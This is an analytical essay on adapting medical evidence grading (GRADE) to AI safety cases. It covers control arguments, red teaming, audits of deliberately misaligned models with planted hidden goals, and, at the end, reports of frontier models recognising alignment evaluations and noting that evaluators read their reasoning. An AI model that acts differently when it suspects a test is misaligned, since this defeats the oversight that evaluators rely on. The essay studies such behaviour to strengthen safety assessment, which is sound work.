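# Grading the strength of evidence in AI safety cases for deployment decisions

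## Clinical evidence grading and AI safety cases

Evidence grading comes from medicine. A panel collects the studies relevant to a treatment, rates on a fixed scale how trustworthy their results are, and then decides what to recommend to doctors and patients. The most widely used method is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. A safety case, which comes from engineering, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, have begun to write safety cases, or similar documents, to justify releasing a model.

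A developer deciding whether to release a model might have benchmark scores, a report from external testers who spent two weeks trying to break the safeguards, a forecast of how much better the model will get once users give it tools, and the opinions of a few specialists on where the danger begins. This evidence varies greatly in value, and someone has to use it to reach a yes or a no. Medical guideline panels share a scale for this kind of task, but AI developers have no shared scale, and it is far from obvious that the medical one would work on their evidence.

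### Why medicine needed a common scale

Hormone replacement therapy is the standard cautionary tale about relying on weak evidence. For a decade, professional organisations told doctors to encourage it in women past the menopause because they believed it substantially cut the risk of heart disease. They relied on observational studies, in which researchers follow people who already take a treatment instead of assigning it at random, and the results were inconsistent. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2008), in *GRADE*, argue that any rigorous rating would have put this evidence in the lowest category. Randomised trials eventually found that the therapy did not reduce cardiovascular risk and may have increased it. Experts can also be too slow to act on strong evidence, as when they took ten years to recommend clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks after good trials had shown that the drugs saved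 lives.

Dozens of systems for rating evidence already existed, and most were crude. A US review covering the years up to 2000 found 40 systems for grading a body of evidence, according to *Developing clinical practice guidelines*. The Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination published one of the earliest systems in 1979. It rated evidence by study design alone, with randomised trials at level I, cohort and case-control studies at level II, and expert opinion at level III. Good evidence then led directly to a strong recommendation. Under such a rule, a small, badly run trial outranks any observational study, however convincing, and nobody has to explain how they weighed benefits against harms.

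In *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*, Atkins, Eccles and colleagues (2004) had twelve assessors judge six prominent grading systems against twelve criteria. The assessors agreed poorly with one another. Most had helped to develop one of the six systems, which Atkins, Eccles and colleagues acknowledge may have biased the scores. The assessors did not think any of the systems would suit professionals, patients and policy makers alike, and they doubted that different people using the same system would reach the same ratings. In later discussions they agreed on some principles, including that judgements about the evidence should appear separately from judgements about benefits and harms.

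GRADE grew out of those discussions. Its developers had started meeting informally in 2000. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* reports that more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use the method.

### How GRADE works

A panel begins by framing a question in four parts, the population, intervention, comparison and outcomes (PICO). In the *GRADE Handbook*, Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013) instruct panels to choose outcomes by how much they matter to the people affected, regardless of what researchers have measured. Panel members can score the importance of each outcome from 1 to 9. Outcomes scored 7 or above are critical, meaning important enough to determine the decision. If no study has measured a chosen outcome, its row stays in the evidence table but is left empty, so that a well-studied minor outcome doesn't replace an unstudied major one unnoticed.

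The next step is a systematic review, which searches for all the relevant studies by a stated method and estimates the effect on each outcome. The panel then rates the certainty of evidence separately for each outcome, since a set of trials may provide good evidence about deaths but poor evidence about side effects. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains the four levels of certainty roughly as follows.

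| Certainty of evidence | What it means |
|---|---|
| High | The raters are very confident that the true effect is similar to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate |
| Low | The true effect might be markedly different from the estimate |
| Very low | The true effect is probably markedly different from the estimate |

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and observational evidence starts at low. Raters then look for five kinds of trouble, each of which can cost one or two levels:

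- Risk of bias: flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies that could push the result away from the truth.
- Inconsistency: studies of the same question give results that differ more than they should.
- Indirectness: a mismatch between what the studies examined and what the panel needs to know. The patients may be of a different kind, or the surgeons far more practised than those in an ordinary hospital. The studies may also have used a surrogate endpoint, a measure that takes the place of the outcome that matters.
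- Imprecision: too few patients or events. The practical test is whether the decision would change if the truth lay at one end of the 95% confidence interval and not the other.
- Publication bias: studies that somebody ran and never published. Raters have to draw conclusions about evidence they cannot see, and the suspicion is greatest where industry paid for most of the published work.

Rating up is less common than rating down and mostly applies to observational evidence. Raters may do it when the effect is very large, as with hip replacement for severe arthritis, when larger doses bring larger effects, or when an effect appears even though every remaining bias would have shrunk it. The panel usually takes the lowest rating among the critical outcomes as the rating for the whole decision. These ratings require judgment, and BMJ Best Practice acknowledges that two people can reasonably disagree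 about the certainty of the same studies. The method gives them a record of where they disagree.

The panel then makes a recommendation for or against the intervention and grades it as strong or conditional ("weak" in older texts). Nearly everyone in the situation should follow a strong recommendation, while whether to follow a conditional one depends on a person's values or circumstances. According to *Core GRADE 7* (2025), panels make strong recommendations when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones. The certainty of evidence is one of several considerations. For instance, good trials show that staying on the blood thinner warfarin after a first unexplained clot prevents further clots but causes more bleeding. Patients differ on whether that trade is worth it, so the recommendation should be conditional even though the certainty is high. Panels can also make a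 strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence, but only under restricted conditions.

GRADE is still changing. A new GRADE Book has been replacing the handbook chapter by chapter since 2024. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) opened a seven-part series that reduces the guidance to its essentials, partly because the guidance was spread over so many articles.

### From trials to advice: steroids for covid-19

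The German national guideline for patients in hospital with covid-19 is a small example of the whole process. The panel assessed corticosteroids, cheap drugs that damp down the immune system, and the most important outcome was death within 28 days. It found six randomised trials with 7,595 patients, and five of them, with 7,527 patients, reported deaths. The pooled results showed an absolute reduction of 2.8 percentage points, or about one death fewer for every 36 patients treated. *Key summary of German national treatment guidance for hospitalized COVID-19 patients* rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate for deaths, one level below the starting grade for randomised trials, and low for adverse events. The panel nevertheless made a strong recommendation to give dexamethasone to patients with severe or critical disease.

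The restriction to severe disease matters as much as the rating, because advice based on the same trial of the same drug was reversed for patients with milder disease. In RECOVERY, the largest of the trials, 22.9% of patients on dexamethasone died, compared with 25.7% of those on usual care, but the benefit was very uneven. The figures were 29.3% and 41.4% among patients on ventilators, and 23.3% and 26.2% among those who needed only oxygen. *Clinical Characteristics, Diagnosis, and Treatment of Major Coronavirus Outbreaks* reports that the World Health Organization and the US National Institutes of Health both recommended steroids for those two groups and advised against them for patients who did not need oxygen.

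### Safety cases

Engineers also came to distrust overly simple rules. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, developers used to assure safety by showing that a product followed specific design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave developers no reason to examine the safety of their own system comprehensively. The safety case was the alternative, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) traces its spread to defence, aerospace, software and self-driving cars. Safety cases are also common in nuclear power and aviation. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition from the British defence ministry's standard, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

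The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them otherwise. A list of good practices followed does not count as an argument. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this model does not pose unacceptable risk in this deployment", and breaks it into sub-claims. Evidence, such as test results, supports the claims, and arguments connect each piece of evidence to a claim. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), recent AI work has adopted this layout, known as claims, arguments, evidence. Some engineers also attach a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities.

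AI safety cases draw on a few main types of argument, which Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out:

- An inability argument holds that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- A control argument holds that the model, whatever it could do if unrestricted, cannot cause the harm given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
- A trustworthiness argument holds that the model could cause the harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended.

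Clymer and colleagues add a fourth type for future use, deference, in which humans rely on the assessments of AI advisers that have proved credible. They expect developers to move down this list as models become more powerful.

Even the inability argument, the simplest of these, depends on several steps. A red team, meaning people hired to think like attackers, works out how someone could use the model to cause a disaster. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. If the model fails the tasks, the developer still has to show that the failure reflects the limits of the model's ability, which requires further training aimed at the tasks; that nobody will make the model more capable while it is in use; and that the red team was about as inventive as the users it was imitating. If any of these claims is false, the conclusion may be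 wrong even though the test result is sound.

A safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows how large the gap between evidence and claim can be. Its hypothetical developer must show that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The evidence consists of a risk identification report, an expert consultation, capability evaluations, an external red-teaming report and a forecast of future improvements. No test directly measures a probability that small, so the case depends on how credible each of these five sources is, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be sufficient. There is also no agreed threshold. Clymer and colleagues, also as an illustration, mention an acceptable 0.1% chance of catastrophe over a deployment, which is thousands of times more permissive for harm of a similar size.

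Critics say that safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues accept that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

### Who writes them and who reads them

In principle, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator acts on it. Companies arrange and name these roles differently, usually within a safety framework, which is a company-wide policy for managing the risks of all its frontier models. A safety case covers one system, and it must also justify the framework's thresholds, which the framework itself can leave unjustified. Showing that a model stayed below a threshold is of little use if nobody has shown that the threshold is set at the right level.

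Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Risk Report. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, covers what these reports contain, their publication and redaction, and how outsiders review them. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the company's directors, has had the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers.

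In 2024, Google DeepMind's framework used the engineering term itself, defining one level of protection as a "safety case with red team validation". AISI welcomed this, along with Anthropic's plan at the time for "affirmative cases" at higher capability levels. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the coding company Magic were the first four companies to publish frameworks. In these early frameworks, the companies identified dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them, and explained how they would measure them and what they would do once a model crossed a threshold. A developer can build an inability argument from these elements, and Buhl and colleagues proposed doing so as the starting point for a safety case.

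Legislators then built on companies' voluntary frameworks, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report incidents within 72 hours, according to "New York RAISE Act" in The Paypers (November 2026). Neither law, as described there, sets a scale for rating the evidence behind a framework or a release. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their access to the market, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...".

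### What safety cases state about their own evidence

The broadest review of this literature is by Lee and colleagues, who mapped 112 studies of safety cases and structured safety arguments published up to August 2025. They found that the typical AI safety case makes a conditional claim (safe within these limits) and supports it with empirical tests. Red-teaming, stress tests and audits appear throughout the literature. Many of the cases don't state how good that evidence has to be: whether the testers were independent, how much of the problem the tests covered, how recent they were, whether anyone could reproduce them, and which claim each result supports. Lee and colleagues describe criteria for evidence quality as "inconsistently stated". They also found that comparative claims often rest on a baseline whose own safety nobody had established, and that at most a tenth of the studies tied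 their claims to monitoring after release.

The finding is limited because the review gives no figure for "many" and several of its 112 studies are not about AI. The review also excluded most grey literature, so it describes what researchers propose more than what companies file. Still, practice is unlikely to be much more exact than the proposals. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), written from the perspective of the older discipline of safety assurance, also finds significant limitations in the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have sketched. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, attribute part of the difficulty to a lack of stable scientific consensus in a field where the technology changes quickly.

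Lee and colleagues respond with a taxonomy and a set of templates. They sort evidence into seven families, including empirical tests, formal proofs, field data and expert judgement, and would require authors to state their quality criteria. This would be an improvement, but the taxonomy does not rate the strength of the evidence. The difference from medicine is sharpest for expert judgement. Guyatt and colleagues object to treating expert opinion as a category of evidence. They argue that every rating needs expert judgement to interpret the studies, and that experts' reports of their own experience should be rated as very low certainty. Under that rule, a safety case that relies on specialists to say where a dangerous capability begins would lose most of its credibility, unless the specialists could cite firmer evidence than their own experience.

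Nobody appears to have published an application of GRADE to an AI safety case. The closest existing schemes rate other things. Clymer and colleagues score sixteen example arguments for practicality, maximum strength and scalability. These scores measure how good a type of argument could become, not the evidence a particular developer holds. Lee and colleagues used eleven questions, scored on a five-point scale, to decide which papers to include in their review, and one of the questions concerned the standing of the journal or conference.

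An adaptation of GRADE for AI safety cases would also need a different name. The GRADE Working Group, which was founded to reduce the number of grading systems in use, discourages "modified GRADE approaches", and an AI version would have to change a good deal, starting with the privileged place of the randomised trial. The group's current definition of certainty is easier to apply to AI. Certainty can now mean confidence that the true value lies on one side of a chosen threshold, as well as confidence that an estimate is close to the truth. The claim that a model's risk is below the acceptable level fits this definition, provided that someone has specified the level.

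## Stating a safety claim so that its evidence can be rated

GRADE panels rate the certainty of evidence for one outcome of one precisely worded question. The main claim of an AI safety case is usually much vaguer. A claim such as "This model does not pose unacceptable risk in this deployment" does not specify who might misuse the model, what they could do without it, which harm the developer has in mind, or how much of that harm would be acceptable. Two reviewers who agree about every flaw in the test results could still give different ratings because they filled these gaps differently.

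### Turning a claim into a target question

In the Core GRADE series, Guyatt calls the exact question behind a decision the "target PICO". A developer can build a target question for an AI model from the same four parts (population, intervention, comparison and outcome). Patients who take a drug bear its effects themselves, but when someone misuses an AI model, other people get hurt. The population therefore has to be the users whose behaviour might change, and harm to the victims belongs under the outcome.

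The intervention is the release of a fixed version of the model with particular safeguards and a particular form of access. Releasing a model only through the company's filtered interface is a different intervention from releasing its weights for download, because anyone can run the downloaded model without the filters. Each time the developer updates the model or loosens a filter, the intervention changes and the old evidence becomes indirect.

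The comparison causes the most trouble. Schünemann and colleagues list failing to consider all relevant alternatives as a frequent error in framing questions. For example, a panel that recommends one of three blood thinners has to say whether it prefers that drug to no treatment or to the other two, since the certainty may be high for one drug and low for another. An AI developer could compare a release with no release, with its own previous model, or with the tools that people already have. The previous model is probably the easiest to test against, but this comparison can mislead. If ten successive models each add slightly less risk than the limit allows, every model passes its comparison, but the total added risk could be almost ten times the limit.

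Some researchers add a T for time to PICO, but Schünemann and colleagues consider this unnecessary. Time belongs in the outcome ("deaths within one year"), and the setting belongs in the population.

The developer also has to decide how broad the question should be. Schünemann and colleagues would group patients together only if the treatment plausibly has about the same effect on all of them. By that standard, novices and trained microbiologists belong in separate groups, because a model that explains basic laboratory technique might greatly increase what a novice can do and teach the microbiologist nothing. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, suggests that the first people to attempt an attack with AI help will probably be those who could almost have managed without it. If so, a safety case that covers only novices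 leaves out the more important group.

### A worked example: biological misuse

Suppose a developer claims that "Model X does not pose unacceptable risk of biological misuse". The table shows one way to make the claim precise. The details and the limit are invented.

| Part | Original claim | Target question |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Not stated | People with a biology degree, but no experience with dangerous pathogens, who want to cause mass harm |
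| Intervention | "Model X" | Version 1.2, available through the company's interface, with a filter on biology questions and bans for repeat offenders |
| Comparison | Not stated | Search engines, textbooks and AI models that the same people can already use |
| Outcome | "Biological misuse" | An attack that kills 1,000 or more people within two years of release |
| Limit | "Unacceptable" | An added probability of 1 in 10,000 over the two years |

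The claim is now that, compared with existing tools, releasing version 1.2 with these safeguards adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the probability that someone in this group kills 1,000 or more people within two years. It may be false and will certainly be hard to support, but reviewers can tell which evidence is relevant to it.

To make a decision, the developer would also need a question about experienced virologists, and further outcomes for smaller attacks and for the downsides of the safeguards, such as a filter that blocks vaccine researchers. Test scores are surrogates for these outcomes, so they do not belong in the outcome row. Schünemann and colleagues tell panels to note a surrogate beside the outcome it replaces rather than list it as an outcome. A low score on a virology test is therefore evidence about attacks, and should be rated like any other evidence.

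### Certainty that risk lies below a limit

With a limit in place, raters know what they are rating their certainty about. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this the target of the certainty rating. Raters first choose a threshold, either the null (no effect) or the minimal important difference (the smallest change that patients would consider important). They then estimate the absolute effect and see which side of the threshold it falls on. If the threshold is the minimal important difference, they rate their certainty that the effect is important when the estimate exceeds it, or unimportant when the estimate falls short.

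The choice of threshold can change the rating even when the evidence stays the same. Pooled trials of steroids for pneumonia found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Raters who want to know only whether steroids save any lives have no reason to rate the evidence down for imprecision, because the whole interval shows a benefit. The same is true if they decide that a benefit matters only when it saves at least 5 lives per 1,000. If they set the threshold at 10, they rate the evidence down because the interval includes smaller benefits.

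A safety case usually makes what GRADE calls a "little to no effect" claim, where the effect is a harm. Suppose that in the example the best estimate of the added risk is 2 in 100,000, with a plausible range from zero to 3 in 10,000. The estimate is below the limit of 1 in 10,000, so the raters would rate their certainty that the risk is acceptable, and they would lower that rating because the range extends past the limit. They would not lower it for this reason if the limit were 1 in 1,000. If the best estimate were 5 in 10,000, they would instead rate their certainty that the model exceeds the limit, and high certainty would be a reason to hold the model back. Readers therefore can't interpret "high certainty" in a safety case unless it also states which claim was rated.

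Developers who claim "no meaningful uplift", meaning no meaningful increase in what people can do, still have to choose a number for how large an increase would be meaningful. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge that when an estimate is close to zero, even raters who chose the null as their threshold have to decide how large an effect would be important. They also insist on judging importance by absolute effects, because halving a risk could mean reducing it from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%. Similarly, a model that doubles a novice's chance of success could be trivial or alarming, depending on the original chance.

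Guyatt and colleagues want the threshold to reflect the values of patients or the public, and they note that reviewers may leave it to guideline panels, which usually consult more widely. For AI, this suggests that the people who run the evaluations should not also set the threshold. Whoever sets it should do so before the results come in. In the pneumonia example, a rater who had already seen the interval could have avoided rating down by choosing a threshold of 5 instead of 10.

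### GRADE beyond treatment trials

Once raters have a target, they need a starting level for the evidence. Randomised trials start high because random assignment tends to balance the groups, even on differences that nobody thought to measure. But Schünemann and colleagues apply this rule only to questions about the effects of treatments and other ways of managing patients. GRADE's developers have set other starting levels for other kinds of evidence, and these are more useful for AI because few AI evaluations are randomised trials.

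**Test accuracy.** To measure a diagnostic test's accuracy, researchers give it to patients who may have the disease and check each result against a reference standard, the best accepted way of making the diagnosis. Such a study starts with a high rating as evidence of accuracy, even without randomisation, but Schünemann and colleagues warn that it often provides low-certainty evidence for a recommendation. For instance, CT scans miss fewer kidney stones than an older X-ray method. The extra stones they find are smaller and more likely to pass without treatment, and no randomised trial has shown whether patients benefit from finding them.

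AI capability tests resemble diagnostic tests that lack a reference standard. To find out how often a test wrongly clears a dangerous model, evaluators would need a set of models already known to be dangerous. As a substitute, researchers can train a model to misbehave, for example by giving it a hidden goal, and then check whether an audit catches it.

Experiments on deliberately misaligned models also resemble animal research in which scientists induce a disease to study it. In *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence*, Hooijmans, de Vries and colleagues (2018) propose that evidence from randomised animal experiments start with a high certainty rating. Raters first write the clinical question and derive an animal question from it. They then check for indirectness twice, once between the experiments and the animal question and once between the animals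 and human patients.

Evidence that starts with a high rating may not keep it. Hooijmans and colleagues tried their method on three studies of probiotics for acute pancreatitis, with 102 rats in total. The odds of death were 46% lower with probiotics, but the confidence interval ran from 76% lower to 22% higher. They rated the evidence down two levels for risk of bias and imprecision and one more for indirectness, leaving it at very low. One problem was that in most of the animal studies they reviewed, the animals received probiotics before they had the disease, while the patients in question are already ill. Planted flaws in AI models raise a similar doubt, since they may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. Low ratings seem to be normal in preclinical research. *Bone physiological adaptations to whole-body vibration in mouse models* rated its own evidence low or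 very low and described this as typical of such studies.

**Modelled evidence.** Evidence from mathematical models has no fixed starting level of certainty. In *GRADE Guidelines 30*, Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues say that the certainty of a model's output depends on the credibility of the model and the certainty of each input. The output cannot be rated higher than the lowest-rated input to which it is sensitive. The review *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening* applied a similar rule, starting its modelling studies at the lowest certainty among their main inputs.

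A weak estimate caps the rating only if the conclusion is sensitive to it. A crude risk model for the biological example multiplies the number of serious attempts in two years by the chance that the AI model turns a failed attempt into a successful one. Suppose good evidence puts that chance at no more than 1 in 1,000, but the number of attempts is a guess. If the experts' guesses range from one attempt every 200 years to one every 40 years, the added risk is at most 5 in 100,000. That is below the limit across the whole range, so the guess does not cap the rating. But if they cannot rule out an attempt every two years, the added risk could be 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. The conclusion is then no more certain than the guess, however good the other evidence is.

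Brozek and colleagues also advise modellers to describe the ideal model before they look at the available data, so that they do not choose its structure for convenience. *Developing WHO guidelines*, which discusses modelling in World Health Organization guidance, adds that modellers should not be the only people who judge a model's credibility. For a safety case, people from outside the team that built the risk model would also need to judge it.

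### What could start high in AI

Nobody has agreed on starting levels for AI evidence. Carrying over GRADE's precedents gives roughly the following.

| Evidence | Closest medical precedent | Claim it bears on directly | Starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Randomised trial | Access to the model changes how well these people do this task | High |
| Capability test that the model passes | Accuracy study | The model can do these tasks | High |
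| Capability test that the model fails | Accuracy study without a reference standard | The model cannot do these tasks | Low, unless the test has reliably identified capable models |
| Red teaming that breaks a safeguard | Direct demonstration | Someone can break the safeguard | High |
| Red teaming that finds nothing | Uncontrolled case series | Attackers cannot break the safeguard | Very low |
| Controlled experiment on deliberately misaligned models | Randomised animal experiment | The audit catches flaws of the planted kind | High |
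| Risk model | Modelled evidence | The risk is below the limit | Lowest level among the inputs that could change the answer |
| Expert judgement | None | Depends on what the experts know | None; rate the evidence behind it |

Capability tests and red teaming have two rows each because success and failure are not equally strong evidence. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may have needed better tools, more training or a better prompt. SecureBio therefore treats test scores as lower bounds on what a model can do. It still considers a failure useful for ruling out a danger, but only if the evaluators tried seriously to elicit the most the model could do. This is a difficulty for safety cases, since an inability argument relies entirely on failures.

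GRADE does not count expert judgement as a type of evidence. Schünemann and colleagues ask panels to describe what an expert's opinion is based on, which could be anything from a few cases in the expert's own practice to a systematic review.

None of these starts high as evidence for the claim in the worked example. Even an uplift trial measures performance on a task, while the claim is about mass deaths. The approach Hooijmans and colleagues took with animal studies seems better than starting all AI evidence at low, because raters give credit for a well-run experiment and then record the mismatch as a separate reason for rating down. The developer can then see whether it needs a better experiment or a more relevant one.

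The high start for uplift trials also depends on how researchers run them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. Four of the principles come from a standard framework in social science:

- Construct validity: whether the outcome measures the skill of interest or only something easy to score.
- Internal validity: whether access to the AI caused the difference between the groups. Participants in the control group may secretly use a model, or the developer may update the model halfway through.
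- External validity: which other people, tasks and settings the result applies to.
- Statistical conclusion validity: whether the data are sufficient to support the conclusion.

The fifth is transparency, so that others can check the work. Most of these principles correspond to reasons for rating down evidence in GRADE. Poor internal validity is risk of bias, weak statistics are mostly imprecision, and problems with constructs or generalisation are forms of indirectness. Inconsistency has no obvious counterpart among the principles because it appears only when raters compare several studies, and the field has few to compare.

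The guidelines would also make target questions easier to write, because researchers following them would specify the population, task, organisational context and AI system that each study's findings cover. This would help reduce confusion over the word "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines* notes that one RAND paper uses it for any gain in human performance from AI access, while OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model.

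*Principles and Guidelines* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. This protects against reporting an effect that does not exist, but it is risky in a safety case because it makes it easier for a developer to report "no significant uplift" from a trial that was too small to detect any. *Principles and Guidelines* also calls for effect sizes with confidence intervals. These are more useful for a safety claim because raters can check whether the whole interval lies below the limit.

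### Ranking evidence by type

SecureBio has proposed a hierarchy of evidence specifically for biological risk. Theoretical arguments are at the bottom, followed by capability tests, uplift studies in real laboratories and, at the top, incidents and near-misses. Demonstrations have no tier because SecureBio regards them as a way of presenting evidence. SecureBio argues for capability tests partly on the basis of cost. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run again, while an uplift study with enough participants costs millions and may be out of date when the next model appears. SecureBio compares capability tests to the laboratory studies that come before clinical trials of a drug.

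This hierarchy ranks evidence that a danger exists, and its order does not apply to evidence that a danger is absent. An incident may be persuasive evidence of risk, though SecureBio admits that investigators would struggle to prove that AI made the difference. A year without incidents is very weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, so a developer can make almost no use of the top tier to argue that a model is safe. GRADE would also rank a single incident lower than this hierarchy does as evidence of what AI caused, since Schünemann and colleagues would usually rate case reports as very low.

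Philosophers of medicine have a more general complaint about such rankings. *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies* (Jerkert, 2021) cites critics, including Adam La Caze and Robyn Bluhm, who understood the hierarchy to rank evidence by study design alone, as the Canadian system of 1979 did. Ranking by design alone would be indefensible. SecureBio itself considers an uplift study with ten friends and a rented laboratory hardly better than anecdote, although the study would belong to a higher tier than a careful benchmark.

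Jerkert replies that "stronger" can have at least four meanings. It could mean that every study of one type beats every study of the other, that a study beats an otherwise identical one of the other type, that the best studies of one type beat the best of the other, or that typical studies of one type beat typical studies of the other. He argues that the last meaning fits GRADE most closely, because raters can move evidence up or down from its default starting level, so evidence that starts lower can end up rated higher.

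The reply works better in medicine than in AI, because medicine has a long record of trials and observational studies from which to judge what is typical. SecureBio counts only one uplift study so far that was large enough, which is too few to establish what uplift studies are typically like. Until there are more, the high starting level given to uplift studies has to rest on the logic of random assignment. Jerkert also concedes that the ranking is little help in combining evidence, because it can't be used to decide whether a trial with one bias is better than an observational study with another.

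Blunt (2015), in *Hierarchies of Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine*, accepts that GRADE survives the earlier criticisms but still wants medicine to abandon hierarchies. He objects that GRADE directs attention to a treatment's average effect and away from how much the effect varies between patients and why. This objection is more serious for AI misuse than for most drugs. A model that greatly helps one would-be attacker in a hundred and doesn't help the rest has a small average effect, but the attacker it helps is the one who matters. Developers can partly address this when they write the target question by using the share of participants who complete the whole task, rather than their average score, as the trial's outcome. They would also need enough participants to have a reasonable chance of including someone like that attacker.

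## Bias and imprecision in a single evaluation

Once an evaluation has a target question and a starting level, raters look for reasons to lower that level. They can judge two of GRADE's five reasons, risk of bias and imprecision, mostly from the evaluation itself. More data reduces imprecision but not bias. If a model behaves better under test than in ordinary use, testing it on ten thousand prompts instead of five hundred will give a more precise estimate, but the estimate will still be too favorable.

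### What the clinical checks correspond to

*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the flaws that bias tools for randomised trials most often look for. Researchers may assign patients to groups predictably, fail to blind patients, doctors or assessors to who got the treatment, or lose track of some patients' outcomes. RoB 2, the tool of the Cochrane network of reviewers, also covers departures from the planned treatment, outcome measurement and selective reporting. The table gives a rough counterpart for each, and for leaked outcomes.

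| Flaw in a clinical trial | Counterpart in an AI evaluation | Usual effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steers patients into one group | Evaluators change the prompts or the model version after seeing results | Model looks safer |
| Patients know which treatment they have | Evaluation awareness: the model recognises or suspects a test | Model looks safer |
| Patients do not get the treatment as planned | Weak elicitation: evaluators do not bring out the most the model can do | Model looks less capable |
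| Outcomes leak early | Contamination: the model saw the test items in training | Model looks more capable, or better at refusing |
| Outcome data are missing | Evaluators drop runs that crashed, timed out or ended in a refusal | Either direction |
| The measuring instrument is faulty | The automated grader is unreliable | Either direction |
| Researchers do not publish some trials | The developer does not publish some runs | Model looks safer |

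Allocation means the same thing in an uplift trial as it does in medicine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds the problem of spillover, where participants in the same class or team pass on what they learned from the model. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole teams.

Most other AI evaluations have no control group, which isn't always a flaw. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of more than 97,000 outpatient colonoscopies, after which 1.64 patients per 1,000 were hospitalized with intestinal bleeding. Such bleeding is very rare in any given month without the procedure, so they accept the study as high-certainty evidence of harm. Similarly, evaluators don't need a control group to measure how often a model gives harmful answers, but they do need one to learn whether those answers help anyone who already has a search engine. They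 still have to fix the prompts and the model version in advance. Otherwise they can steer the result, just as a doctor can steer a trial's result if they can guess which group the next patient will join.

A missing safeguard does not always cause bias. ROBUST-RCT, a newer clinical tool that Guyatt and colleagues favour for its simplicity, has raters ask first whether the researchers put a safeguard in place and then whether its absence mattered. Newborn babies, for example, do not need to be blinded. In a heart failure trial, unblinded doctors could distort the mortality results by giving one group more of the many other effective drugs. They could hardly do so in a multiple sclerosis trial, because no other drug is known to affect mortality in that disease. The same two questions are useful for AI evaluations, especially when raters assess blinding.

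### Evaluation awareness

AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

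The 96% figure isn't enough on its own to show that blinding failed completely. Every patient in a placebo-controlled trial knows that the pills may be placebos, and the trial stays blind as long as patients can't tell which pills they have. Similarly, if Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of its ordinary work, its behaviour under test would probably carry over to that work. Raters therefore need to know how often the model suspects a test when there is none.

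AISI has worked on this comparison with other models. It built test software that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, basing it on Petri, Anthropic's open-source framework. Models suspected a test much less often with this software than with Petri. AISI also took tasks from its staff's real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and ran summaries of them through the software. This helps distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial surroundings.

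The measured rate of awareness also depends on what evaluators count. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state showed in 43% of transcripts that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice (discussed in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The shares for three earlier Anthropic models were between 32% and 36%. Counting only what a model writes would miss some cases, since Anthropic acknowledges that awareness in Mythos 5, an earlier model, was "not always verbalized".

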